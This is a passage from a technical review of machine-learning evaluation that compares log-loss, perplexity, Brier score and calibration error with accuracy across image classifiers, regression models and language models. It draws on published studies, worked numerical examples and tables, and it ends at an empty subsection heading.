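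A better proof would not tighten this bound much. Bartlett and colleagues derived the tightest possible bound of this kind for two classes, and it still allows 44 percentage points of excess error at an excess log-loss of 0.1. The worst cases involve forecasts near 0.5. For example, if the true chance of rain is always 0.55 and the forecast is always 0.499, the excess log-loss is only about 0.005, but the forecaster predicts a dry day every time and is wrong 55 percent of the time instead of 45.

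The guarantee is much stronger when few cases are near fifty-fifty. Suppose every true probability is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A model on the wrong side of 0.5 then has an excess log-loss of at least 0.368 on that case, and its chance of error is at least 0.8 higher than necessary. Dividing the two shows that the excess error is at most 2.2 times the excess log-loss. An excess log-loss of 0.01 therefore allows about 2 percentage points of excess error instead of 14. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version in which the bound tightens as near-ties become rarer. Log-loss should therefore track accuracy more closely on tasks where the input nearly determines the answer.

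### Models with a single level of confidence

The simplest way to see how the two measures can disagree is to consider a two-class model that always has the same confidence $c$. If its accuracy is $a$, its log-loss is

$$-a \ln c - (1 - a)\ln(1 - c)$$

As long as $c$ is fixed above 0.5, this falls in a straight line as accuracy rises. At a confidence of 0.8, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the log-loss by 0.014. At 0.99, it lowers it by 0.046. Models with similar confidence therefore rank the same way on both measures. Trouble starts when confidence differs:

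| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.423 |

The overconfident model is right 85 percent of the time, more often than the 80 percent model, but its log-loss is slightly worse than that of a coin toss. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.65 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.85, which brings its log-loss below that of the 80 percent model without changing its accuracy. Its log-loss is below the 80 percent model's at any confidence between about 0.68 and 0.95, so it has to be seriously miscalibrated to have the higher log-loss. At a confidence of 0.99, it would need an accuracy of 89.3 percent to match the 80 percent model's log-loss.

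Zhang gives the extreme example of a coin that lands heads 99.9 percent of the time. One model gives heads a probability of 1 and another gives it 0.1. The first model is far better for most purposes, but its average log-loss becomes infinite once the coin lands tails, whereas the second model's is about 2.3. Zhang considers this a fundamental shortcoming of maximum likelihood. However, the problem arises only because the first model gives tails a probability of exactly zero. If it gave tails a probability of one in a million, its log-loss would be about 0.014, far lower than the second model's.

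### Equal-perplexity curves

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) uses the single-confidence model to work out when the less accurate of two models has the better perplexity. The paper starts from a model with a given accuracy and confidence, raises the confidence, and solves for the accuracy that keeps perplexity the same. Plotting these accuracies against the increase in confidence gives an equal-perplexity curve. A more confident model that falls below the curve has worse perplexity than the original, even if it is more accurate.

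Suppose the starting model has an accuracy of 50 percent and a confidence of 0.6. A new model with a confidence of 0.9 needs an accuracy of at least 72 percent to have a better perplexity. At 70 percent, its perplexity would be worse than the starting model's, even though the starting model is no more accurate than guessing. As the new model's confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100 percent.

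The curves can also slope downwards. If the starting model has an accuracy of 90 percent but a confidence of 0.6, a new model with a confidence of 0.8 has a better perplexity even if its accuracy is only 77 percent. Veličković and colleagues conclude that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, but in this example the more confident model has the better perplexity because the first is badly underconfident. Fitting a temperature to each model would put both pairs in the right order.

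To find out how often such reversals happen in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on the parity task. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the correct output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saved the model every 100 steps, and tested each saved version on new strings.

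On strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between log-loss and accuracy was −0.94, so the two measures largely agreed. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so versions with a worse log-loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

This is one training run on a task that the researchers chose because transformers trained on it generalise poorly to longer strings, so it doesn't show how common reversals are elsewhere. But the mechanism is general. A model that has learned to be confident on familiar inputs can stay confident on unfamiliar ones even after its accuracy on them has fallen. If all the versions have accuracy close to 50 percent, log-loss depends almost entirely on confidence.

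### Confident mistakes in long sequences

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a language model can get a long sequence wrong with almost no effect on its average log-loss. The task is to copy a string of bits. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. Most common ways of encoding a token's position meet this condition.
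- It always outputs the most probable bit.
- Its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive floor, so no single loss is infinite.
- There is an infinite string of which it copies every initial stretch correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is below 1/2.

Then, for every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string of that length incorrectly, with an average log-loss at most slightly above $-\ln(1 - \gamma)$. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the average log-loss on the incorrectly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

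The proof changes one bit of the original string. An earlier theorem about these transformers shows that changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities if the last symbol stays the same. One bit is a tiny fraction of a long string, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. If the floor on output probabilities is one in a million, the loss on that bit is at most 13.8, which adds at most about 0.001 to the average loss over 10,000 bits.

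Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string with a final 1. As the strings grew, the probability of correctly copying the string with the 1 fell sharply, while its log-loss approached that of the all-zero string. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its output too early.

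The theorem is consistent with the ln 2 bound because only one bit in 10,000 is wrong. The log-loss is averaged over bits, but a single wrong bit makes the whole string incorrect. The total log-loss over the string would still reveal the mistake, since the wrong bit alone adds at least 0.693. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's result comes mainly from averaging. The theorem also shows only that such strings exist, not how often a user would come across one.

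### Two calibrated models in the wrong order

Correcting confidence removes every reversal between models that each have a single level of confidence, but reversals can remain when a model's confidence varies from case to case. Suppose model A gives its top answer a probability of 1 in half of all cases and is always right in those. In the other half, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time. Model B always gives its top answer a probability of 0.78 and is right 78 percent of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

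| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Log-loss | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |

Model B is more accurate, but model A has a much lower log-loss. Temperature scaling changes nothing, because the best temperature for both is already 1. The difference in log-loss comes entirely from the refinement term. Model A separates easy cases from unpredictable ones, while model B's predictions are slightly informative about every case. Model A also has the better Brier score, so its advantage doesn't depend on the logarithm.

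Which model is better depends on its use. A clinic that must act on every top answer would make fewer mistakes with model B. If it could send uncertain cases to a specialist, it might prefer model A, which makes no errors on half of all patients.

These reversals are limited in size. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (Hu and Xing, 2013) discusses the lowest and highest error rates possible at each level of entropy for two classes. For a calibrated model, entropy equals log-loss. At model A's log-loss of 0.347, the error rate can be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent, and model A is at the upper end. At model B's log-loss of 0.527, the range is 22 to 38 percent, and model B is at the lower end. The ranges overlap only between 22 and 25 percent, so a reversal between calibrated models with these log-losses can't exceed about three percentage points.

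Calibrated two-class models with the same log-loss can differ in accuracy. The difference can be largest at a log-loss of 0.500, where one model can have an error rate of 20 percent and another 36 percent, a gap of 16 points. If two calibrated models differ enough in log-loss, the one with the lower log-loss must be more accurate. Model A, for example, is certain to be more accurate than any calibrated two-class model with a log-loss above 0.562.

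### The same conflict in regression

In regression, a model predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than a class. The usual counterpart of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Log-likelihood is now the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the observed value. For a normal distribution with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$,

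$$\text{LL} = -\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In regression, variance plays the role that confidence plays in classification. For a given variance, a lower RMSE always means a higher log-likelihood, but a model with a lower RMSE than another can still have a lower log-likelihood if its variance is poorly chosen.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, built an example with 100 noisy points from a sine wave. They fixed one model's noise variance at 1.6, though the true variance was 0.1, and it recovered the wave well (RMSE 0.355). The other model was fitted with its variance left free and missed the wave (RMSE 0.737), but had the higher log-likelihood. By the formula above, a forecast with an RMSE of 0.355 scores about −1.19 with a variance of 1.6, but −0.38 with the best variance. With an RMSE of 0.737,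 no fixed variance gives more than −1.11.

In their other example, fitting the variance does not help. The true relationship is a straight line through the origin, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One model has the right line but assumes normal noise. The other assumes Laplace noise, but its line must have an intercept of 0.45 instead of zero. Deshpande and colleagues fitted the remaining parameters of both models to 100,000 points and tested them on another 395,000.

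| | Right line, wrong noise | Wrong line, right noise |
|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood | −1.420 | −1.389 |
| RMSE | 1.000 | 1.025 |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. The true distribution would have a log-likelihood of −1.347. The model with the wrong noise scores 0.073 lower, and the model with the wrong line only 0.042 lower. RMSE doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, so only the wrong line makes it worse. Both regression examples depend on a model being wrong in some respect, because the true distribution would have the best expected score on both measures. Deshpande and colleagues reply that real models are always wrong in some respect, and recommend choosing a measure that suits the purpose of the analysis.

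Because log-likelihood depends partly on accuracy, a gain in log-likelihood is also harder to interpret. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) discusses Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates a network's uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units. The method's inventors reported log-likelihoods at least as good as those of two rival methods on all ten standard data sets. But the method also had a lower RMSE on nine of the ten, so its higher log-likelihood may have come from better predictions rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

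## The correlation measured in image classifiers

The claim that log-likelihood is highly correlated with accuracy comes from a comparison of ensembles. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, or from several versions of the same network, and one reason to use it is to get better probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues wanted to find the best ways to build ensembles, so they first had to decide how to score them.

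They used three collections of labelled pictures: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On the two CIFAR sets they trained four networks, called VGG16, ResNet110, ResNet164 and WideResNet, and on ImageNet they trained ResNet50. These designs date from 2014 to 2016, so the results are now part of the history of the subject. The ensembles came from these methods:

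- Deep ensembles train the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights. This took 128 copies of each network on each CIFAR set and 50 copies of ResNet50.
- Snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD and fast geometric ensembling save several versions of a network during one training run.
- SWA-Gaussian fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, and draws new versions from it.
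- Dropout, variational inference and the K-FAC Laplace approximation add random noise to a single network and average the resulting predictions.
- Test-time augmentation can be combined with any of these. It shows each member of the ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of the picture.

Across these ensembles, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variance in accuracy that a linear fit to log-likelihood accounts for, which is at least 74 percent before scaling and 90 percent after. The Brier score was also nearly linear in log-likelihood, which suggests that the result has little to do with the logarithm itself.

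### Why the temperature comes from the test set

The higher figure is for the calibrated log-likelihood, which Ashukha and colleagues measure by fitting the temperature on one half of the test set and scoring the other. Holding back part of the training set instead would mean training the network on less data than its published competitors, making the comparison unfair. Using part of the test set avoids this, but the score then varies more because it depends on fewer images and on how they are split. Swapping the halves and averaging over several random splits reduces this variation.

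An ensemble outputs averaged probabilities instead of logits, but the logarithms of those probabilities can serve as logits, because the softmax function turns them back into the same probabilities.

The procedure treats the model and its temperature as one system. It removes only the part of the calibration term that a single number can correct, and doesn't change the refinement term. This is enough to strengthen the correlation with accuracy. For a model with a single level of confidence, log-loss is linear in accuracy only when that confidence is fixed. Differences in confidence between models scatter the points around the line, and fitting a temperature to each model removes much of the scatter.

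*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, takes the same precaution. It fits one temperature per model by minimising log-loss on validation data, and uses the corrected probabilities in all later analyses. It reports log-loss, the Brier score and several versions of ECE before and after the correction.

### A reversed ranking on ImageNet

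A deep ensemble of 50 ResNet50 networks is the clearest example of a misleading temperature. The error rate was 20.63 percent when every network saw the centre of each ImageNet photograph. It fell to 19.39 percent when each network saw a different random crop, but the raw log-likelihood got worse.

Ashukha and colleagues trace the problem to the extreme random crops that are conventional for ImageNet. Such a crop may show only a small part of the object, and averaging over many of them presumably left the ensemble less confident than its accuracy justified. With the best temperature for each ensemble, the log-loss was 0.739 with random crops and 0.788 without, so log-loss and accuracy ranked the two ensembles in the same order. Milder crops also fix the calibration, but extreme crops followed by temperature scaling can give better predictions if the ensemble is large. With five networks,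 and so only five crops of each photograph, augmentation raised the calibrated log-loss from 0.823 to 0.855.

Temperature also affected the comparison between methods on the CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-10, with every architecture except VGG16, a single ordinary network performed nearly as well as dropout, variational inference and K-FAC Laplace once each method used its best temperature. Part of the apparent advantage of the more elaborate methods had come from a better default temperature. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles of VGG16 and WideResNet moved to first place after calibration.

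### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves open

A correlation coefficient depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Suppose log-loss is a straight-line function of the error rate plus scatter that is equally large at every accuracy. If a set of models has a correlation of 0.95, a subset with half the spread in accuracy would have a correlation of about 0.84, and one with a quarter of the spread about 0.61. People usually choose between models with similar accuracy.

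In a rough check using the published CIFAR-10 results, the correlation between error rate and calibrated log-loss is 0.95 across 34 combinations of network and method, covering single networks and ensembles that average ten predictions. Within individual networks, the correlation is 0.81 for VGG16 and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the other three, so it does not come from mixing strong and weak networks.

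The models are also all convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. Ashukha and colleagues trained them with conventional methods on clean pictures, without techniques such as mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and can change a network's confidence. Nearly all the results are for networks that had finished training, but during a single training run log-loss can worsen while accuracy improves. The high correlation is therefore evidence about models made in similar ways and tested on data like their training data.

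When two methods perform similarly, the one with the lower error rate can also have the higher log-loss. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ten predictions per picture, variational inference had an error rate of 5.50 percent and a calibrated log-loss of 0.184. Cyclical SGLD had a higher error rate, 5.71 percent, but a lower calibrated log-loss, 0.176. Both gaps are larger than the reported variation between repeated runs.

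### Two readings of the same correlation

The correlation may mean that log-likelihood is a good summary, since a score that responds to both accuracy and confidence should rise when a model makes fewer mistakes. Ashukha and colleagues recommend calibrated log-likelihood as a generally reasonable measure. They use it to calculate how many independently trained networks each ensemble matches, and they get the same ranking of methods when they repeat the calculation with other measures.

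The other reading is that log-likelihood mostly reflects accuracy, which makes it hard to see the quality of a model's uncertainty. If accuracy accounts for 90 percent of the variance in log-likelihood, a method that promises better uncertainty can score better simply by making fewer mistakes. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a much larger set of image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Log-loss, the Brier score and the error rate were all highly correlated, so plots of log-loss mostly repeated the plots of accuracy. They therefore fitted a straight line that predicts log-loss from the error rate, and plotted the residuals, which are each model's actual log-loss minus the predicted value. A negative residual means that the model's log-loss is better than its accuracy alone would suggest.

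The same calculation for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with ten predictions per picture for the ensembles, gives:

| Method | Error rate | Calibrated log-loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 4.57% | 0.148 | +0.008 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 5.00% | 0.160 | −0.001 |
| SWA-Gaussian | 5.49% | 0.171 | −0.014 |
| Variational inference | 5.50% | 0.184 | −0.001 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.69% | 0.178 | −0.017 |
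| Cyclical SGLD | 5.71% | 0.176 | −0.020 |
| Dropout | 5.82% | 0.224 | +0.023 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 5.82% | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Single network | 5.83% | 0.223 | +0.021 |

Error rate and log-loss rank only four of the 36 pairs of methods in opposite order, but the residuals give a different ranking. The deep ensemble is best on both measures, yet its residual is positive. This is weak evidence against its probabilities, because a residual depends on which other models are in the fit and on the assumption that the relation is linear. The comparison between dropout and K-FAC Laplace is more reliable because it needs no fit. Their error rates are equal, but K-FAC Laplace's log-loss is 0.023 lower, so its probabilities contain information that accuracy doesn't measure.

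The right reading depends on what the score is for. Anyone who needs a single number to choose a model for general use can use calibrated log-likelihood. Showing that a method improves uncertainty estimates requires comparing models of equal accuracy, or reporting the calibration and refinement terms separately.

### Calibration error across model families

Log-loss correlates with accuracy, but ECE has no stable relation to accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones, which suggested a trade-off. Minderer and colleagues re-examined this with 180 models from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. The best models of 2021 did not fit the pattern. Vision Transformers, which adapt the transformer to images, and MLP-Mixer, which also uses no convolutions, were highly accurate and well calibrated.

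Within most families, the larger models were more accurate and had slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. One large Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8 percent and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had 19.4 percent and 0.010. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images, ECE and the error rate tended to rise together, and larger models were better calibrated.

The number of bins can also reverse the correlation. For one family of networks, ECE after temperature scaling was almost linear in the error rate, but the slope was positive or negative depending on how many bins Minderer and colleagues used. More bins mean fewer predictions in each one, so chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. For models that are right more than half the time, these chance gaps shrink as accuracy rises, so using many bins makes the more accurate models look better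 calibrated by comparison.

To find out whether differences in accuracy or calibration matter more in practice, they considered a user who can reject low-confidence predictions at a fixed cost, as a clinic might by sending a scan to a doctor. They compared two networks from the same family. The larger had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the smaller had an ECE 0.009 lower. The larger network had a lower cost at every rejection rate up to 70 percent. Other pairs gave similar results in most settings, though a different cost structure could change them.

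### A census of small networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested a far larger set of networks in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*. They took 39,234 network designs from a public collection called NATS-Bench, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, giving 117,702 trained networks. The designs vary in how their layers connect and how wide they are, but all are small convolutional networks.

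On CIFAR-10, higher accuracy went with lower ECE among networks that were right more than 90 percent of the time. Across all the networks with varied connections, this correlation disappeared. A likely explanation is that accurate networks on this data set are nearly always confident. For example, an automated search for the most accurate network found one with 93.9 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.042. If that network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98 percent. When confidence stays near that level, ECE is roughly confidence minus accuracy, so it falls as accuracy rises. If so, a low ECE in this group adds little information beyond accuracy.

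Tao and colleagues also ranked the networks by ECE before and after temperature scaling, the simplest available correction. The two rankings had almost no correlation, so a network's ECE before scaling is almost useless for predicting how well calibrated it will be afterwards. They note that this agrees with the advice of Ashukha and colleagues to compare models only after calibration. ECE on CIFAR-10 also had little correlation with ECE on CIFAR-100, and among the 1,000 most accurate designs it correlated negatively with ECE on the reduced ImageNet.

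### Newer vision models

The pattern of 2021 did not last either. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE, because they were underconfident. Two of the six show how much of this a temperature can remove:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
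|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

Hekler and colleagues describe a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration. After temperature scaling, though, the more accurate model in this pair also has the lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues had already found strong underconfidence in one model family, the only one in their study trained with label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty.

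Temperature scaling works only on data similar to the data used to fit it. On the two most severe levels of image corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with the unscaled model. A calibrated log-likelihood measured on ordinary test images therefore does not guarantee that a model's probabilities will be reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

In models that combine pictures with text, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error can change sign depending on the calibration method. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a test of medical vision-language models, found that higher accuracy often went with lower ECE in uncorrected models and those with temperature scaling, but frequently went with higher ECE under one penalty-based method.

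Log-loss has tracked accuracy more closely than ECE has, at least in one recent study of robot control. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examined models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and measured how well their confidence before acting matched their success. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, log-loss and the Brier score rose more or less steadily with the failure rate for every model. ECE tended to be lower when failures were rarer for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but showed no such clear trend for UniVLA and NORA.

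## The correlation measured in language models

In the image studies, log-likelihood always meant the average log probability assigned to the true class from a fixed list. For language models, people use the term for at least four quantities, and the evidence that likelihood correlates with correctness differs for each. Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

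- The general-text loss is the model's average log-loss per token on ordinary documents, such as web pages. It has no particular connection with this question.
- The answer probability is the probability of "Canberra" as the continuation of the question, in competition with everything else the model could write.
- The renormalised answer probability is the answer probability divided by the total for the four listed cities.
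- The output probability is the probability the model gave to whatever it wrote itself, right or wrong. It is a kind of confidence, and computing it doesn't require the right answer.

### Loss on general text

Pretraining a language model minimises its loss on general text, and this loss falls predictably as models and training sets grow. Whether a lower loss brings better answers depends first on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. This reportedly holds even if the models differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokeniser.

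Even if two models with the same loss always had the same accuracy, that would not make accuracy easy to predict. It could stay at chance over a wide range of losses and then jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports how often the relation is smooth, using results on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, performance improved steadily as the loss fell and was roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some of them performance got worse as the loss fell, or rose and then fell, and on others it jumped suddenly, scattered widely or had no trend.

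The text used to measure the loss also matters. Models trained on different corpora need a common test text, and Lourie and colleagues found that changing this text can reverse a comparison. They tested models trained on two large corpora, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it answer questions about passages.

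Trends also varied between studies that used the same tasks. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one group of models because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in another group with a wider range of losses. A narrow range also lowers the correlation among image classifiers of similar accuracy.

The 39 percent figure describes the shapes of trends, not how often a curve fitted to small models correctly predicts larger ones, although later work sometimes cites it that way. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation on one training run of the open model OLMo 3 7B. They fitted curves relating loss to accuracy on versions saved during the first 80,000 training steps, then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

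The predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average, about the same as predictions based only on the number of training steps. The errors ranged from 0.1 points on ARC Easy to 13 points on ARC Challenge, although both benchmarks consist of school science questions. One run isn't enough to establish how often such fits fail, but it shows that a good fit on early versions doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for later ones.

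### Ranking models from different families

The correlation between loss and accuracy is weakest when the models have little in common. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text and their accuracy on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, came from six base families and had undergone six kinds of training after pretraining. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.25 on three of the benchmarks to 0.54 on SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions.

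With 18 models, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.2, so the differences between benchmarks mean little. The average may be low because training a model to reason can greatly improve its answers without making it better at predicting web pages. It may also be low because the families don't all share a tokeniser, which makes losses per token hard to compare.

Measuring the loss on more relevant text did not help. A method called rBridge computes the log-loss on worked solutions written by a stronger model, giving more weight to tokens to which that model assigned higher probability. The mean correlation between this weighted loss and accuracy was 0.33.

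Patel and colleagues got much better rankings from a learned combination of token statistics. Three strong open models wrote solutions to the benchmark problems, and each of the 18 models then processed the last 1,000 tokens of every solution. The researchers computed 80 statistics from the predictions at each token, such as how often the model's most probable token matched the solution's, with extra weight on rare tokens. They trained a ranking function on four benchmarks and 60 percent of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks with all 18 models. The mean correlation over all such splits was 0.81.

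The comparison between 0.81 and 0.36 is biased towards the learned ranking, which, unlike the plain loss, was trained on the accuracy of many of the same models on other benchmarks. A model that is good at one reasoning benchmark is usually good at others. The best single statistic, chosen by the same procedure, reached 0.54. Still, the result suggests that a model's token probabilities contain much more information about its ability than their average logarithm does.

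Perplexity can also mislead when two models differ only in how they were fine-tuned. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, once normally and once with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one document. On science topics, the private model often had the lower perplexity, but 53.6 percent of the claims in its articles were correct, against 56.1 percent for the normally trained model. The gap in accuracy is small, and an automated checker judged the claims, but human raters also found more unsupported claims from the private model on a separate set of AI topics.

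### From log-likelihood to accuracy on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, accuracy is computed from the probabilities of the listed answers, so it is possible to see where the connection with log-likelihood weakens. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation for each question:

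1. Start with the log-likelihood of the right answer.
2. Exponentiate it to get the answer probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options to get the renormalised answer probability:

$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_j p(\text{option}_j)}$$

4. Score the question 1 if the right answer has the largest probability among the options, and 0 otherwise.

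"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, it calculated how strongly the score at each step from log-likelihood to accuracy correlated with the computing power used to train the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Exponentiating the log-likelihood did not change rank correlations, because it preserves order. Renormalising over the answer options cut the share to 40 percent, and scoring the answers as right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy avoided that last drop but did not restore the correlation lost by renormalising. Results were similar on the other benchmarks.

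These are all correlations with computing power, not between log-likelihood and accuracy. The 90 percent figure means that bigger training runs almost always make the right answer more probable, not that models with higher log-likelihood answered 90 percent of the questions better.

Log-likelihood and accuracy can differ because accuracy also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a question with four options where the right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if it is all on one of them. The log-likelihood of the right answer is the same in both cases.

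Training can also raise the probability of a wrong option faster than that of the right one. Here are invented figures for the question about Australia:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sydney | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Perth | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Renormalised answer probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |
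| Top option | right | wrong |

The larger model has learned that the name of a well-known Australian city is likely to come next. This doubles the probability of Canberra but raises that of Sydney even more. In the real models, too, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as computing power increased. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

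The ln 2 bound does not usefully limit the error rate here, because both models give most of their probability to text outside the four options and therefore have log-losses far above 0.693.

Part of the final drop in correlation, from renormalised probability to accuracy, occurs because the score on a single question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't closely follow a smooth quantity. A benchmark's average over hundreds of questions may be much smoother. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging won't remove the problem entirely, because shifts of probability between wrong options don't cancel out as random errors would. The larger drop, at the renormalisation step, can't come from rounding to 0 or 1, since the renormalised probability is still continuous.

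### Choosing training data with small models

A poor measure of one model's accuracy can still help predict another model's accuracy. Developers often train small models on several corpora to find out which corpus would produce the best large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 25 corpora. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each corpus with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models.

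The aim was to predict which of two corpora gives the more accurate model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters predicts about 80 percent of the 300 pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

For much smaller models, the probability of the right answer (adjusted for the answer's length) was at least as good a predictor as accuracy on most tasks, and clearly better on five of the ten. On those five, its success rate was roughly constant across model sizes, while accuracy caught up only as the small models neared the size of the large ones. Once the small experiments used more than about a tenth of the large model's compute, accuracy tended to become the better predictor, and answer probability sometimes became less predictive than before.

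The renormalised answer probability and the margin between the right answer and the most probable wrong one both behaved like accuracy, with a weak signal in small models and a stronger one near the target size. As in the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, scores that ignore the wrong options change smoothly and are informative early, but scores that compare the options are closer to what the benchmark measures.

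The raw probabilities probably don't measure whether a small model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted which corpus was best about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text about the test's subject a model was trained on. A corpus with more science makes every scientific-sounding answer more probable, and may also produce a large model that answers science questions better.

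On two programming benchmarks in the same study, small models almost never wrote a working program, so their accuracy contained almost no information about the corpus. Scoring them instead by the probability they gave to a correct program raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about chance to 80 percent. On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change left the predictions near chance. Judging the large models by answer probability too raised the share to more than 80 percent. On those mathematics problems, likelihood in small models therefore predicts likelihood in large models, but not the large models' accuracy.

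The models in this study differ only in size, training data and random seed, which makes the task much easier than ranking unrelated models. For example, rBridge was the most efficient known method for ranking these 25 corpora before the work of Patel and colleagues, but it could hardly rank the 18 reasoning models. The corpus results also come from models with at most 1 billion parameters and one fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, so they may not hold for the largest models.

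### The probability of a model's own output

If likelier outputs are more often correct, a user who doesn't have the right answers could trust a model's probable outputs and check the others, or generate several answers and keep the most probable. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) show that these two uses need different kinds of correlation. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks, with eight decoding methods (procedures for turning next-token probabilities into text).

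#### Across the questions in a dataset

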